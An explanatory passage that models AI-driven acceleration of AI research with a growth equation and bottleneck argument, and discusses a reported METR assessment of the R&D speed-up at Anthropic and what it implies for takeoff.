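AI systems can also help to build their successors, and this feedback does pass from one generation to the next. Economists' models of research suggest a simple way to describe it. Let A be the capability of AI systems. Suppose AI's contribution to research grows as A^λ, while each further percentage gain becomes harder to find in proportion to A^b. Then

growth rate of A = k·A^(λ − b)

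where k is a constant. The equation has feedback like the logistic, but no headroom. The difference λ − b determines what happens.

| λ − b | Time for each doubling of A | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% less than for the one before | Unlimited growth in finite time |
| 0 | The same every time | Exponential growth |
| −0.5 | 41% more than for the one before | Growth that keeps slowing but never stops |

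In the first row, if the first doubling takes a year, the equation reaches infinity after 3.4 years. No real quantity can do that, so some limit missing from the equation would have to take effect first. In the last row, growth has no ceiling, but after ten doublings the next one takes 32 times as long as the first. Progress can therefore slow down even while AI speeds up research, if new ideas get harder to find faster than AI's contribution grows.

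The parts of research that AI cannot speed up, which could include waiting for experiments to run or for new chips, also limit its pace. If they take a fifth of the total time, research can never go more than five times as fast, however capable the AI becomes.

METR (2026) tried to measure the speed-up at one company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own work on research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR warns that much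 of it had several plausible interpretations.

A single estimate of the speed-up cannot determine λ − b. If the rate stays at twice the old one, AI will make two years' worth of progress, measured at the old rate, every year. If each year's worth of progress doubles the rate again, the next year's worth takes six months, the one after it three months, and the whole infinite series fits into one year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, likewise concludes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. A second measurement after another year's worth of progress would help to separate these cases, because the rate would still be twice the old one if it were constant but four times the old one if it were compounding.

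The lack of visible diminishing returns is weak evidence against a ceiling on capability, because a linear brake barely slows growth at first. If the ceiling were ten times the present level, growth would now be only 10% slower than without one, a difference far too small to detect in METR's estimate, which ranges from 1.3 to 3. A logarithmic brake like the one in *GATE* would slow growth much earlier, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish a weak brake from a slightly smaller contribution by AI.
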